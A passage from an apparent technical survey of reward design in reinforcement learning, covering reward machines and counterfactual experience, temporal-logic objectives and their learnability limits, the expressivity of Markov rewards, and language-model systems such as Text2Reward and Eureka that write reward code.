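| u₂ (counterfactual) | finished | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent has never touched the key, but its table now has a value of 0.5 for stepping onto the goal after opening the door. As the agent keeps exploring, this value spreads to other squares in u₂. By the time it first completes the earlier stages, it may already have learned the way from the door to the goal.

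The extra experiences are as accurate as the real one because the machine state does not affect how the environment responds to an action. The next state s′ would have been just as likely in u₁ or u₂. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this fact to extend the standard convergence proof for Q-learning to CRM. With a table of Q-values, CRM converges to an optimal policy in the limit if the agent keeps trying every action in every pair (s, u).

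Optimal here means optimal for the machine's rewards. A machine that gives a reward every time the agent picks up the key can lead to the same endless loop as a plain bonus. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that reward machines generally don't solve the problem of designers forgetting to penalise something or leaving a loophole.

CRM also needs steps that would be useful in more than one machine state, and the real DoorKey environment has few of these. Its state already shows whether the agent holds the key and whether the door is open, so the machine state adds almost no information. An agent can reach the goal only after opening the door, so the counterfactual experience of reaching it in u₀ pairs an environment state with a machine state that never occurs with it. In tabular learning, updating the entry for that pair doesn't help the agent.

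The 2018 version of the method, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), keeps a separate set of Q-values for each machine state. When Q-values are stored in tables, QRM and CRM make identical updates. But with neural networks, QRM trains one network per machine state, while CRM trains a single network that takes the machine state as an input.

### Dividing the task into stages

Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM) learns a separate policy for each transition in the machine. In the key task, one policy fetches the key, another opens the door and a third goes to the goal. Each policy receives the machine's usual reward, plus a bonus when it causes its own transition and, optionally, a penalty when it causes a different one. A higher-level policy chooses which of these to follow next. If the agent has to collect coffee and mail in either order, for example, the higher-level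 policy can learn to start with whichever is closer. The agent trains all the lower-level policies at once, using the same counterfactual calculation as CRM.

Each stage is much shorter than the whole task, so agents often learn quickly with HRM. But they may settle on a suboptimal route, because each lower-level policy is trained to finish its own stage as soon as possible. Suppose there are two keys, the first 3 steps from the start and 10 from the door, and the second 5 steps from the start and 4 from the door. The route through the first key takes 13 steps, and the route through the second takes 9. At γ = 0.9, however, a bonus of 1 for finding a key is worth 0.9² = 0.81 if the agent takes the first key and only 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, if it takes the second. The key-fetching policy therefore learns to take the first. The higher-level policy cannot correct this, because it can only choose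 whether to fetch a key, not which one.

CRM avoids this problem because its Q-values include everything that happens after the agent finds the key.

### Potentials calculated from the machine

A simple reward machine can also supply a potential function, so the designer does not have to invent one. Toro Icarte and colleagues treat the machine as a small decision process in which the agent can make any event happen in one step, and they calculate the optimal value v* of each machine state. For the key task at γ = 0.9, these values are 0.81 for u₀, 0.9 for u₁ and 1 for u₂, the same as the optimal values in the three-step version of the task.

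One might expect these values to serve as the potential, but Toro Icarte and colleagues use Φ = −v*. The potentials are therefore −0.81, −0.9 and −1, with 0 for every terminal state. The shaping reward is γΦ(u′) − Φ(u), as before:

| Step | Shaping reward | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in u₀ | −0.729 + 0.81 = 0.081 | 0 |
| Find the key | −0.81 + 0.81 = 0 | 0 |
| Stay in u₁ | −0.81 + 0.9 = 0.09 | 0 |
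| Open the door | −0.9 + 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| Stay in u₂ | −0.9 + 1 = 0.1 | 0 |
| Reach the goal | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |

Their explanation is that the reward for waiting rises from one stage to the next, which gives the agent a reason to move on. This incentive is indirect, because the agent gets a shaping reward of 0 for the step that finds the key, less than the 0.081 it gets for staying put. With Φ = v*, the signs would be reversed, and the agent would get a small penalty for each wasted step.

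The negative potentials also give a positive shaping reward for bad endings. If the grid contains a pit that ends the episode, falling into it from u₀ gives a shaping reward of 0 + 0.81 = 0.81, and falling into it from u₂ gives 1. The designer can't fix this by giving the pit a lower potential than the goal, because policy invariance is guaranteed only if all terminal states have the same potential.

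Shaping still leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because it adds the same discounted total, here 0.81, whatever the agent does. An agent that falls into the pit on its first step receives the whole total at once. Until it has found the goal, though, the agent cannot tell from its rewards that falling into the pit is a mistake.

### Experiments on grids

Toro Icarte and colleagues first tested the methods on the office grid, with four tasks: delivering coffee, delivering mail, delivering both, and patrolling four locations. In every task the agent had to avoid the decorations. They ran 60 trials, in which the agent switched to the next task after each episode. They stored Q-values in tables and started them at 2, which is higher than the usual return and so encourages the agent to explore.

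Agents trained with CRM quickly learned to solve all four tasks optimally and did far better than the cross-product baseline. With HRM, agents learned faster at first but settled on suboptimal policies. When the researchers trained agents on the coffee-and-mail task alone, CRM still outperformed the baseline, but by a smaller margin. The advantage is larger with several tasks because CRM and HRM can use each step to improve the policies for all of them.

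The second test was a grid based on the game Minecraft, with ten tasks in which the agent gathers materials and makes things. To make a bridge, for example, it must collect iron and wood in either order and then use a factory. On ten random maps with six trials each, the methods ranked similarly, but the gaps between them were much larger. Rewards were so rare that plain Q-learning had almost no chance of succeeding.

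The researchers measured performance by the average reward per step, scaled so that an optimal policy scores 1. HRM's detours look less serious by this measure than by discounted return. If the best policy finishes a task in 100 steps and another takes 104, the second scores 0.96. With discounted return, it would score 0.66 at γ = 0.9 and 0.41 at γ = 0.8.

### Experiments with continuous movement

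In water world, the agent moves around a box where coloured balls bounce off the walls, and it must touch certain balls in a given order. Positions and speeds are continuous, so the researchers replaced the table with a version of DQN. They trained agents on ten tasks at once, using ten maps and two trials per map. CRM again led to the best policies, while HRM again learned faster at first but reached a lower final performance. CRM and QRM performed about equally well, but CRM's single network needed 1,024 units in each of three layers, while QRM used several networks with 64 units in each of six layers.

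HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged robot with six joints, and the agent chooses how much force to apply to each. The researchers used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) here, a relative of Q-learning that can handle continuous actions. In the first task, the robot had to run back and forth between two points for 1,000 steps. The reward machine gave a reward of 1,000 for each lap, and the agent received a small penalty for using force.

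Averaged over 20 runs, CRM agents completed about 9 laps by the end of training and HRM agents about 6. The difference came from the turns, where CRM agents learned to slow down before reaching each point, while HRM agents ran at full speed and overshot. Agents trained with plain DDPG on the pairs (s, u) were still no better than random after 30 million steps, which took more than three days.

Toro Icarte and colleagues designed the second HalfCheetah task to favour HRM. The robot had to run in one direction past a series of markers, and it received a reward of 1,000 only at the last one. Running to the next marker as fast as possible is close to the best way to reach the last, so HRM loses little by optimising only for the next marker. Agents trained with HRM reached the end in fewer than 90 steps. With CRM, some runs produced agents that took about 120 steps, but the results were unreliable.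 The experiences CRM imagined for other machine states rarely included a reward, because only the last transition had one.

Automated shaping helped Q-learning and CRM on the grids, but it did not help HRM there or any method in the continuous environments. In the multitask water world experiment, it made every method worse. The mismatch with starting values that Müller and Kudenko described may be part of the reason. On the grids, with a starting value of 2 and γ = 0.9, a first attempt raised an action's Q-value only if the total reward was above 0.2. In a task like the one with the key, a wasted step gives at most 0.1, so the action's Q-value falls and the agent tries another action. A neural network's first estimates are usually close to 0, so even wasted steps can look attractive.

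CRM and HRM also need more computation for each step in the environment, because they make one update for every machine state or every transition. With several tasks, they do this for the machines of all the tasks. Average training times were:

| Experiment | Cross-product baseline | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office grid, one task | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
| Minecraft-like grid, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
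| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
| HalfCheetah, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |

The learning curves compare methods after equal numbers of steps, which suits a real robot, where steps are limited. CRM took about 38 times as long as the baseline on the Minecraft-like grid, so in a fast simulation the baseline could take many more steps in the same time. The baseline might still have failed with the extra time, though, as the results after 30 million steps on HalfCheetah show.

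### Machines derived from plans

A designer who writes a machine by hand may prescribe more than the task requires. If the machine for the bridge requires the agent to get wood, then get iron, then go to the factory, an agent that starts next to the iron has to walk past it to get wood first. CRM will find the best policy for this machine, which is not the quickest way to build a bridge.

*Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using a planning algorithm to produce the machine. The designer describes each high-level action by what it requires and what it changes. Using a factory, for example, requires wood and iron, uses them up and produces a bridge. The algorithm then finds every partial-order plan, one that fixes the order of two actions only when one depends on the other. In the paper's version of the task, the agent can build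 an iron bridge from wood and iron at the factory, or a rope bridge from wood and grass at the toolshed. The machine combines both plans and lets the agent gather the materials in any order. Each transition gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal.

Varricchione and colleagues proved that the optimal policy for this machine is at least as good as the optimal policy for a machine built from any single plan, because the larger machine permits everything the smaller ones permit. Its optimal policy is also the best for the task itself if the description is complete enough that some fastest solution passes through the events of one of the plans. If the designer leaves out of the description that grass can be used to build a bridge, the machine has no path for the rope bridge, and its policy is no longer guaranteed to be the best wherever that bridge would be quicker.

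They tested the method on three tasks: building a bridge, collecting gold, and collecting either gold or a gem. For each task, they generated ten maps of 41×41 squares, in which the best plan depended on where the agent started, and trained agents for 10 million steps per map. Agents trained with the combined machine eventually earned higher rewards than those trained with a single plan, but took longer to reach them, especially in the third task.

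In one example from that task, the agent with the combined machine chose the gem and finished in 60 steps. An agent whose machine allowed only gold by way of a rope bridge took 63 steps. Another, restricted to gold by way of an iron bridge, still could not finish after training. For a designer who doesn't know which plan is best, avoiding such a failure may be worth slower learning. But the combined machine can become very large, since the number of plans may grow exponentially with the number of high-level actions.

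### One policy for many machines

Writing a new machine is usually quick, but the methods described so far then require more training. Toro Icarte and colleagues left open how an agent could learn to follow machines it had never seen. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) trained agents to do this in MiniGrid, the library that includes DoorKey. Their policy receives the machine as an input, through a neural network designed to process graphs, so a designer can in principle change the task by changing the input.

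Training tasks were random sequences of one to five steps, such as going to a ball and then to a red square. The researchers paired these tasks with random levels of up to six rooms. Most pairs were impossible to solve. For example, the reward machine might require the agent to open a red door in a level without one. Agents trained on random pairs learned to solve almost nothing.

The researchers therefore used a curriculum that kept returning to pairs where the agent had done better in the past than it was doing on average. This favours tasks that are possible but not yet mastered. Agents trained this way solved far more of the test problems, which included 150 hand-designed ones. Some versions also made small changes to the machines and levels in the curriculum, and agents trained with these learned faster early on. One version did well even though it started with only single-room levels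 and one-step tasks.

### Counting, stacks and clocks

A reward machine has finitely many states, so it can distinguish only finitely many kinds of history. It can express exactly those tasks whose successful sequences of events form a regular language, meaning a regular expression can describe them. These tasks can involve sequences, choices, loops and rules about what to avoid, but not unlimited counting. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that reward machines cannot express requirements on infinite sequences of events, which some temporal logics can.

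In *Counting Reward Automata* (2023), Bester, Rosman and colleagues give an example in which the agent must visit square A some number of times, then B once, then C as many times as it visited A. If the number is at most 5, a reward machine can track it with a separate state for each count. Without a limit, no reward machine is large enough. Bester and colleagues add counters that the machine can raise, lower and compare with 0. With two counters, such a machine can express any task that a computer program could check. But the agent's policy then also depends on the counter values, so the agent has many more situations to learn about.

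A less powerful addition can be easier to learn with. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) gives reward machines a stack, a memory in which only the most recent item is directly accessible. In its example, an agent has to find treasure in a maze and return by the same route. The machine puts each move on the stack on the way in and removes them one by one on the way out. After 20 moves in four possible directions, there are 4²⁰, or about a trillion, possible stacks, but the agent only needs the top item to know which way to go next.

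In the experiments, agents that could see only the top of the stack learned the task in mazes of 5×5, 10×10 and 20×20 squares. Agents that could see the whole stack succeeded only in the smallest maze. So did agents trained by Q-learning with a counting machine, which had to encode the route as a single large number. Adding counterfactual experiences made the counting agents worse, because there were exponentially many counter values to update. Seeing only the top of the stack is not enough for every task, and the researchers give a way to check when it is. They have not yet developed a counterfactual method for stacks.

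*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) extends reward machines using a language with variables, so a designer can require an agent that has moved north some distance to move south the same distance. The resulting machine may have infinitely many states. Another extension, *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), covers rewards that vary randomly, which an ordinary machine cannot reproduce because each of its outputs is a fixed number.

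In *About Time*, Roy, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) add clocks to reward machines, so that a machine can set deadlines or require the agent to wait. In one example, a taxi has to pick up its passenger by time 14. If time advances in whole units, the agent only has to distinguish the values from 0 to 14 and "later than 14", because all later times have the same consequences, so the number of situations stays finite. They also extend counterfactual experiences to clock values, so that the agent can learn what would have happened if it had arrived earlier or later, and they report consistently higher returns with these experiences.

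### The labelling function

All the results so far assume that the labelling function is correct. In a grid, a few lines of code can check whether the agent is on the key's square. With a camera, the designer may need a trained vision model to recognise the key, and the model will sometimes be wrong. If it falsely reports "key" on 1% of steps, the machine has a 63% chance of leaving u₀ too early within 100 steps. The machine for the key task has no transition back to u₀, so the agent would then go to the door without a key. Toro Icarte and colleagues listed noisy labels as an open problem, and *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) addresses it.

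Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, object to the labelling function for a more practical reason. Most environments don't come with one, and a designer has to extend it whenever a new task needs a new event. They instead attach formulas about the environment's state directly to the machine's transitions, such as a requirement that the agent's horizontal position be at least 5 and less than 6. They proved that Q-learning with such a machine converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions. On versions of the office grid, this method produced exactly the same results as QRM when both used the same random seeds.

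The identical results are expected, since the formulas do the same job as the labelling function. The designer still has to describe the events, but can do so inside the machine without changing the environment's code. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) allows richer descriptions by using formulas about how measured quantities change over time to define events. The system has to store part of the environment's history to evaluate these formulas. Formulas over coordinates are convenient when the state is a few meaningful numbers, but for a camera image, someone would still have to write or train a detector for the key.

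## Temporal logic tasks and the proven limits of reward functions

A designer who writes a reward machine has to choose its states and transitions by hand. With linear temporal logic (LTL), the designer writes the task as one formula, and a program builds the machine from it. Computer scientists developed LTL in the 1970s to specify precisely how software should behave. It can describe tasks that never end, such as patrolling a building. Researchers working on LTL have also proved that some tasks cannot be learned with a guarantee, and related work has identified tasks that no ordinary reward function can express.

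### From a formula to a reward

An LTL formula combines events from the labelling function with "and", "or", "not" and operators about time. F ("eventually") means that what follows is true now or at some later step. G ("always") means that it is true now and at every later step. If the grid with the key and the door also contains lava, the task is

F(key and F(door and F goal)) and G(not lava).

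The agent must eventually find the key, then open the door, then reach the goal, and it must never touch lava. If it must also return the key at the end, the designer replaces "goal" with "(goal and F returned)". The formula G(F a) requires a to happen infinitely often, which suits tasks such as patrolling.

Each infinite run of the agent either satisfies the formula or does not, and the agent's objective is to maximize the probability of satisfying it. Speed doesn't matter, so reaching the goal in 4,000 steps is as good as reaching it in 40.

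*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual way to train an agent on such a formula. A program first translates the formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy it. For the key task, the automaton has three states for the stages before the goal, an accepting state for "goal reached, no lava so far", and a state for "touched lava", which it never leaves. The agent then learns on pairs of environment state and automaton state, as it does with a reward machine, and receives rewards in the accepting state.

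The size of these rewards needs care. In the scheme of Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, the agent receives 1 − γ₁ in an accepting state and discounts later rewards by γ₁. In any other state it receives nothing and discounts by γ₂. A run that takes k steps to reach the accepting state and stays there forever has a return of

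γ₂^k (1 − γ₁)(1 + γ₁ + γ₁² + …) = γ₂^k.

If γ₂ is close enough to 1, this is about 1 for every successful run. How close it must be depends on the environment. Suppose a short route to the goal takes 5 steps and leads into lava 10% of the time, while a safe route takes 20 steps. The safe route is more likely to satisfy the formula. At γ₂ = 0.99, however, the short route has an expected return of 0.9 × 0.99⁵ = 0.86, compared with 0.99²⁰ = 0.82 for the safe one. The safe route has the higher expected return only when γ₂ is above about 0.993, and this threshold varies from map to map.

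Alur and colleagues proved that no translation of LTL into discounted reward machines preserves the optimal policies for every formula when the transition probabilities are unknown. Even some formulas that only require the agent to reach a goal have no such translation.

### Formulas that no algorithm can learn with a guarantee

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, asked when an algorithm can guarantee a good policy after a finite amount of experience. They used the standard of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. After N sampled steps, the algorithm must return a policy whose probability of success is within ε of the best possible, and it may fail with probability at most δ. N can depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't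 know them.

They proved that such an algorithm exists if and only if the formula is decidable within a finite horizon, meaning that there is a number H such that the first H steps of any run determine whether it satisfies the formula.

Two nearly identical environments show why. In both, the agent can press button A or button B. In the first environment, each press of A lets the agent through to the goal with probability p, and each press of B drops it into a sealed pit with probability p. Otherwise, a press does nothing. The second environment swaps the effects of the buttons. The best policy is to keep pressing A in the first environment and B in the second, which leads to the goal with probability 1 for any p > 0.

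Until a press has an effect, the agent cannot tell which environment it is in. It also cannot hedge, because any policy's probabilities of success in the two environments add up to 1. The chance that N presses have no effect is (1 − p)^N, and from this Yang and colleagues derive the requirement

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, the agent needs at least about 160 presses if p is 0.01, 1,600 if p is 0.001 and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no value of N is enough for every environment.

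Discounted rewards avoid the problem by making the distant future unimportant. With γ = 0.99 and p at one in a million, pressing the right button forever has an expected return of about 0.0001, so an agent that guesses wrong loses almost nothing.

Yang and colleagues extended the argument to every formula that is not decidable within a finite horizon. The parts of the key task divide as follows:

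| Requirement | What a finite number of steps can settle | PAC guarantee possible |
|---|---|---|
| F(key and F(door and F goal)) | Success, but not failure | No |
| G(not lava) | Failure, but not success | No |
| Both together | Failure, but not success | No |
| Key, door and goal within 640 steps, with no lava in that time | Both | Yes |

The last row applies to the 8×8 DoorKey grid with lava added, because its episodes end after 640 steps. A time limit is therefore enough to make the task learnable in this sense, although the guarantee may still require an impractically large number of steps.

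Yang and colleagues also tested existing LTL algorithms on the two-button problem, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed to learn a near-optimal policy 90% of the time rose steeply as p fell. An engineer who doesn't know p can't use these results to decide how long to train.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Even a perfect learner needs a reward that expresses the task. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied whether one always exists among Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. They considered three meanings of "task":

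- A set of acceptable policies. All of them must have the highest possible return from the start state, and every other policy must have a lower one.
- An ordering of policies, which can also distinguish a mediocre policy from a terrible one.
- An ordering of trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions. For example, a designer might rank reaching the goal within 30 steps first and opening the door within 20 steps second.

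For each meaning, they proved that some tasks have no Markov reward. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent must use a different action in each state. The states could be two rooms that the agent walks back and forth between, and the actions could be pressing a left or a right switch. The agent may press left in the first room and right in the second, or the other way round. If both policies are optimal, then both switches are optimal choices in each room. Pressing left in both rooms is then also optimal, but the task forbids it. "Always move in the same direction" has no Markov reward for the same reason on a grid where the agent can start on any square.

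Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward function, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another.

They also gave an algorithm that finds a reward when one exists. A policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards, where the weight for each state is the expected discounted number of times the policy visits it. The algorithm calculates these weights for every acceptable policy and for every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state. It then looks for rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same return and the unacceptable ones a lower return, by as large a margin as possible. This is a linear program, which computers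 can solve efficiently. If the largest possible margin is 0, no reward expresses the task.

In a test on a 4×3 grid with a goal and a fire, the acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. Q-learning agents trained on the calculated reward quickly learned an acceptable policy. Agents trained with the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire ended up behaving slightly differently.

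The algorithm is more useful for proving results than for designing rewards, because it needs the transition probabilities and a list of acceptable policies. Anyone who has both could use one of the policies directly. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

### Several objectives, risk and keeping options open

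If the task is to follow a single deterministic policy that depends only on the state, a suitable reward always exists. The designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the action that policy would take, and 0 otherwise. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider it too weak a test to ask only that the desired policy be optimal, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including the mediocre ones that training is likely to produce, and they apply this standard to three kinds of task.

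The first is balancing several objectives, such as speed and avoiding lava, each with its own reward. Skalse and Abate proved that if any single Markov reward ranks the policies as the designer wants, then a weighted sum of the separate rewards does too. The result rules out giving one objective absolute priority, because in a weighted sum a large enough gain in speed makes up for a tiny increase in the risk of touching lava. It also rules out judging a policy by its worst score on any objective, except in special cases. A very large penalty for lava may still lead to the right optimal policy in a particular grid, even though it ranks some other policies wrongly.

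Risk aversion is also hard to express. Skalse and Abate give the example of a designer who prefers a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists would model this preference with a curved utility function, such as the square root, which values the guaranteed return at 2.24 and the gamble at 1.66. But no Markov reward can reproduce such a curve across all trajectories. If γ is at least 0.5 and two rewards rank all trajectories the same way, their returns can differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already earned, and a Markov reward does not depend on that. The exception is an environment where only one path leads to each state, because the state then records the history.

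Skalse and Abate call their third kind modal tasks, because they concern what is possible and not only what happens. An example is "always be able to return to the start". The agent must never enter states from which it can't return, but it doesn't have to return. In a known environment, a designer could list those states and penalize them. But Skalse and Abate proved that if a task really depends on what is possible, no single reward expresses it correctly in every environment. LTL can't express such tasks either, because its formulas describe only what happens in a run. Computation tree logic, a related language that covers alternative futures, can express many of them.

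The modal result is the easiest to work around. A reward program with access to a map could search for a route back to the start at every step. Skalse and Abate would count this as a modal reward, since it takes the transition function as input. Researchers have also developed specialised algorithms for many multi-objective and risk-averse tasks and some modal ones, so reinforcement learning can still be used for them.

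### What memory can and cannot repair

Memory solves the problem with the two switches. A reward machine can record which switch the agent pressed last and give a reward of 1 whenever the agent presses the opposite one. The optimal policies are then exactly the ones that alternate.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) established general conditions under which a reward exists. They objected to defining a task by the policies it permits, because this leaves the agent little to work out for itself, so they started from preferences over histories and gambles between histories. If these preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory, some function u gives each history a utility. A reward that can depend on the whole history then expresses the preferences if it equals the change in u at every step.

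A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, which says that adding the same step to the beginning of two histories must not reverse the preference between them, though it may shrink the difference by a discount factor that depends on the step. The switch task breaks this axiom because continuing with right is better after pressing left, and continuing with left is better after pressing right.

The square-root utility satisfies the four standard axioms, so a reward with enough memory can express it. But no reward, however much memory it has, can express the ranking of a designer who judges each policy by the lowest of several expected scores. Suppose a robot serves two people. Policy A has an expected score of 1 for the first person and 0 for the second, and policy B has the reverse. Tossing a coin at the start to choose between them gives each person an expected score of 0.5. The designer ranks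 the coin toss above both policies, because its lowest expected score is 0.5 and theirs is 0. Yet under any reward, the expected return of the coin toss is the average of the expected returns of A and B, so it cannot be higher than both.

The axioms also require the designer to be able to compare any two outcomes. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this excludes goals with no common measure, and argues for being open to other ways of describing goals. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare eleven languages for describing goals and rate eight of them, including temporal logic and constrained objectives, as more expressive than Markov rewards. Markov rewards have the advantage that standard algorithms can optimize them efficiently.

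These limits also apply to rewards written by a language model, as in Eureka. If no reward function of the available variables can express a task, generating more candidates will not help. The model can write code that stores flags or counters, but the agent then has to observe them, as it does the state of a reward machine. In practice, though, the usual obstacle is probably not that the task can't be expressed. For example, the DoorKey agent that walked in circles had a badly chosen reward for a task that a simple reward expresses well.

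### Guarantees for easier versions of the problem

Researchers have obtained guarantees by changing the objective, by assuming more about the environment, or by giving up a fixed limit on training time.

Discounting changes the objective. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) proved that an objective is PAC-learnable if, for any tolerance, everything after some fixed number of steps changes the score by less than that tolerance. Discounted reward machines meet this condition. In the machine for the key task, at γ = 0.99, reaching the goal after more than 459 steps is worth less than 0.01. Bozkurt and colleagues' rewards also meet it for any fixed discount factors below 1. But those factors may be wrong for the original formula, so the guarantee may apply to a slightly different task.

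Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, studied a version of LTL that discounts the operators themselves and proved that it is PAC-learnable. "Eventually goal" is worth λⁿ if the agent first reaches the goal after n steps. "Always not lava" is worth 1 − λᵐ if the agent first touches lava after m steps, and 1 if it never does. The two together are worth the smaller of these values. With λ = 0.99, an agent that reaches the goal after 20 steps scores at most 0.82. "Always not lava" is also worth 0.82 if the agent first touches lava after 170 steps, so from then on it can walk into lava without lowering its score, even though the formula contains "always".

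Other guarantees keep the original meaning of LTL but require a known lower bound on the transition probabilities. In the two-button problem, an agent that knows p is at least 0.01 can calculate how many presses it needs. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) replaces this knowledge with a series of guesses. In stage k, its algorithm assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ. It collects enough data that, if the assumption is true, it finds a policy within 1/2ᵏ of the best with a failure probability of at most 1/2ᵏ.

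Eventually the guess is low enough. There are only finitely many deterministic policies that depend on the state alone, so the gap between the best of them and the next best is positive. Once the tolerance is below this gap, a near-optimal policy must be optimal. The failure probabilities of all the stages have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. From some stage on, every policy the algorithm produces is therefore optimal. Palasamudram and colleagues proved this for tasks of reaching a goal, and known methods convert other LTL tasks to that form.

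This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, because nobody can say in advance when that stage will come. The worst-case bound on the gap helps little. For 64 states, four actions and transition probabilities in multiples of 0.1, the bound is about 10⁻⁷⁰⁵, and the tolerance doesn't get that small until around stage 2,340. On nine standard benchmarks, the policies stopped improving much earlier, at a median of stage 2. In one of these, the dining philosophers problem, the algorithm found an optimal policy long before it could show that the policy was good, because its upper and lower bounds on the probability of success began to converge only around stage 16.

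The method builds a model of the environment and needs a finite number of states. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* describes guarantees for LTL with continuous states and actions, which most robots have, as an open problem.

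## Eureka, a language model that writes and revises reward code

A designer who uses potentials, reward machines or temporal logic still has to decide what counts as progress. For a robot hand with about twenty joints, that may be the hardest part. In 2023, several groups tried using large language models to make this decision. In Eureka, the best known of these systems, GPT-4 writes a reward function as ordinary Python code, an agent trains on it, and GPT-4 revises the code after receiving a report on the training. Two slightly earlier systems gave the model less freedom or relied on people for feedback.

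### Fixed parts and free-form code

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, had GPT-4 fill in the numbers of a reward whose parts they had written in advance. The reward is minus a weighted sum of costs:

R = −[w₁ n₁(r₁) + w₂ n₂(r₂) + …]

Each r measures an error, such as the difference between the robot's body height and a target height. The function n turns the error into a penalty that is lowest when the error is 0, and w is the weight of that penalty. GPT-4 first describes the requested motion by filling in the numbers and choices in a template. It then translates this description into calls to the prepared functions, which set the targets and weights.

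The system uses a planning program rather than a trained policy. At every step, the program searches for the sequence of actions with the highest total reward, the robot carries out the first action, and the program plans again. The user sees the result at once and can ask for corrections. Yu and colleagues tested the system on nine tasks for a simulated four-legged robot and eight for a simulated arm with a dexterous hand. It reliably solved 90% of them, compared with 50% for a baseline in which GPT-4 called ready-made skills instead of setting a reward.

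With prepared functions, GPT-4 could only specify rewards for what those functions measured. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) has it write the whole reward function instead. The prompt describes the environment as a set of Python classes, lists some useful mathematical functions and can include an example reward from a similar task. The system runs the code and returns any error messages to GPT-4, which reduced the error rate from 10% to nearly 0. An agent then trains on the reward with PPO or a similar algorithm.

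The extra freedom of free-form code mattered for objects with complicated shapes. When Xie and colleagues adapted the earlier method as a baseline, it worked on only two tasks in ManiSkill2, one of their two manipulation benchmarks. Its reward terms treat an object as a single point, which poorly describes an office chair that a robot has to push. Free-form code can calculate distances to many points on the chair's surface.

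On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, agents trained on the generated rewards performed about as well as or better than agents trained on the benchmark's expert-written rewards. Xie and colleagues had tuned the training settings for the expert rewards, so the comparison probably understates how well the generated rewards work. They also taught simulated robots six new movements, including a backflip for a one-legged hopper, with success rates of 94% to 100%. These movements had no task score, so the researchers judged success by watching videos of 100 attempts at each.

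A person can also comment on a video of the trained policy, and GPT-4 then revises the reward. After one comment, a four-legged robot that had been lying upside down learned to lie right side up. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from 0 to almost 100% when the first reward was fairly good, but helped less when it was poor. The researchers provided the comments themselves, though without using the code. Someone has to watch a video after every training run, which limits how many rewards the system can try.

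### How Eureka searches

Eureka replaces the person with an automatic report and tries many more rewards. Ma and colleagues give GPT-4 a description of the task and the part of the environment's source code that calculates the agent's observations. The code shows which variables exist, such as the positions of the fingertips, but leaves out any existing reward. The rest of the prompt contains only general advice, such as to return each component of the reward separately. The search then repeats four steps:

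1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently of one another.
2. The system trains one policy with PPO on each function that runs without errors.
3. It measures the task score of every policy and selects the reward that led to the highest one.
4. GPT-4 receives this reward and a report on its training, and the next round begins.

A search lasts five rounds and covers 80 candidate reward functions. Ma and colleagues ran five separate searches per task, or up to 400 training runs. Each search took less than a day on eight GPUs, because the simulator also runs on the GPUs, which can make training up to a thousand times faster.

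Writing 16 candidates at once also protects against faulty code. If half of all candidates failed to run, the chance that all 16 failed would be 1 in 65,536. In the experiments, the first round always contained at least one working reward.

Each round of Eureka's search builds on the best reward from the previous round, even if an earlier reward scored higher. The prompt contains only the previous round's best reward and its report. At the end, Eureka returns the best reward from any round.

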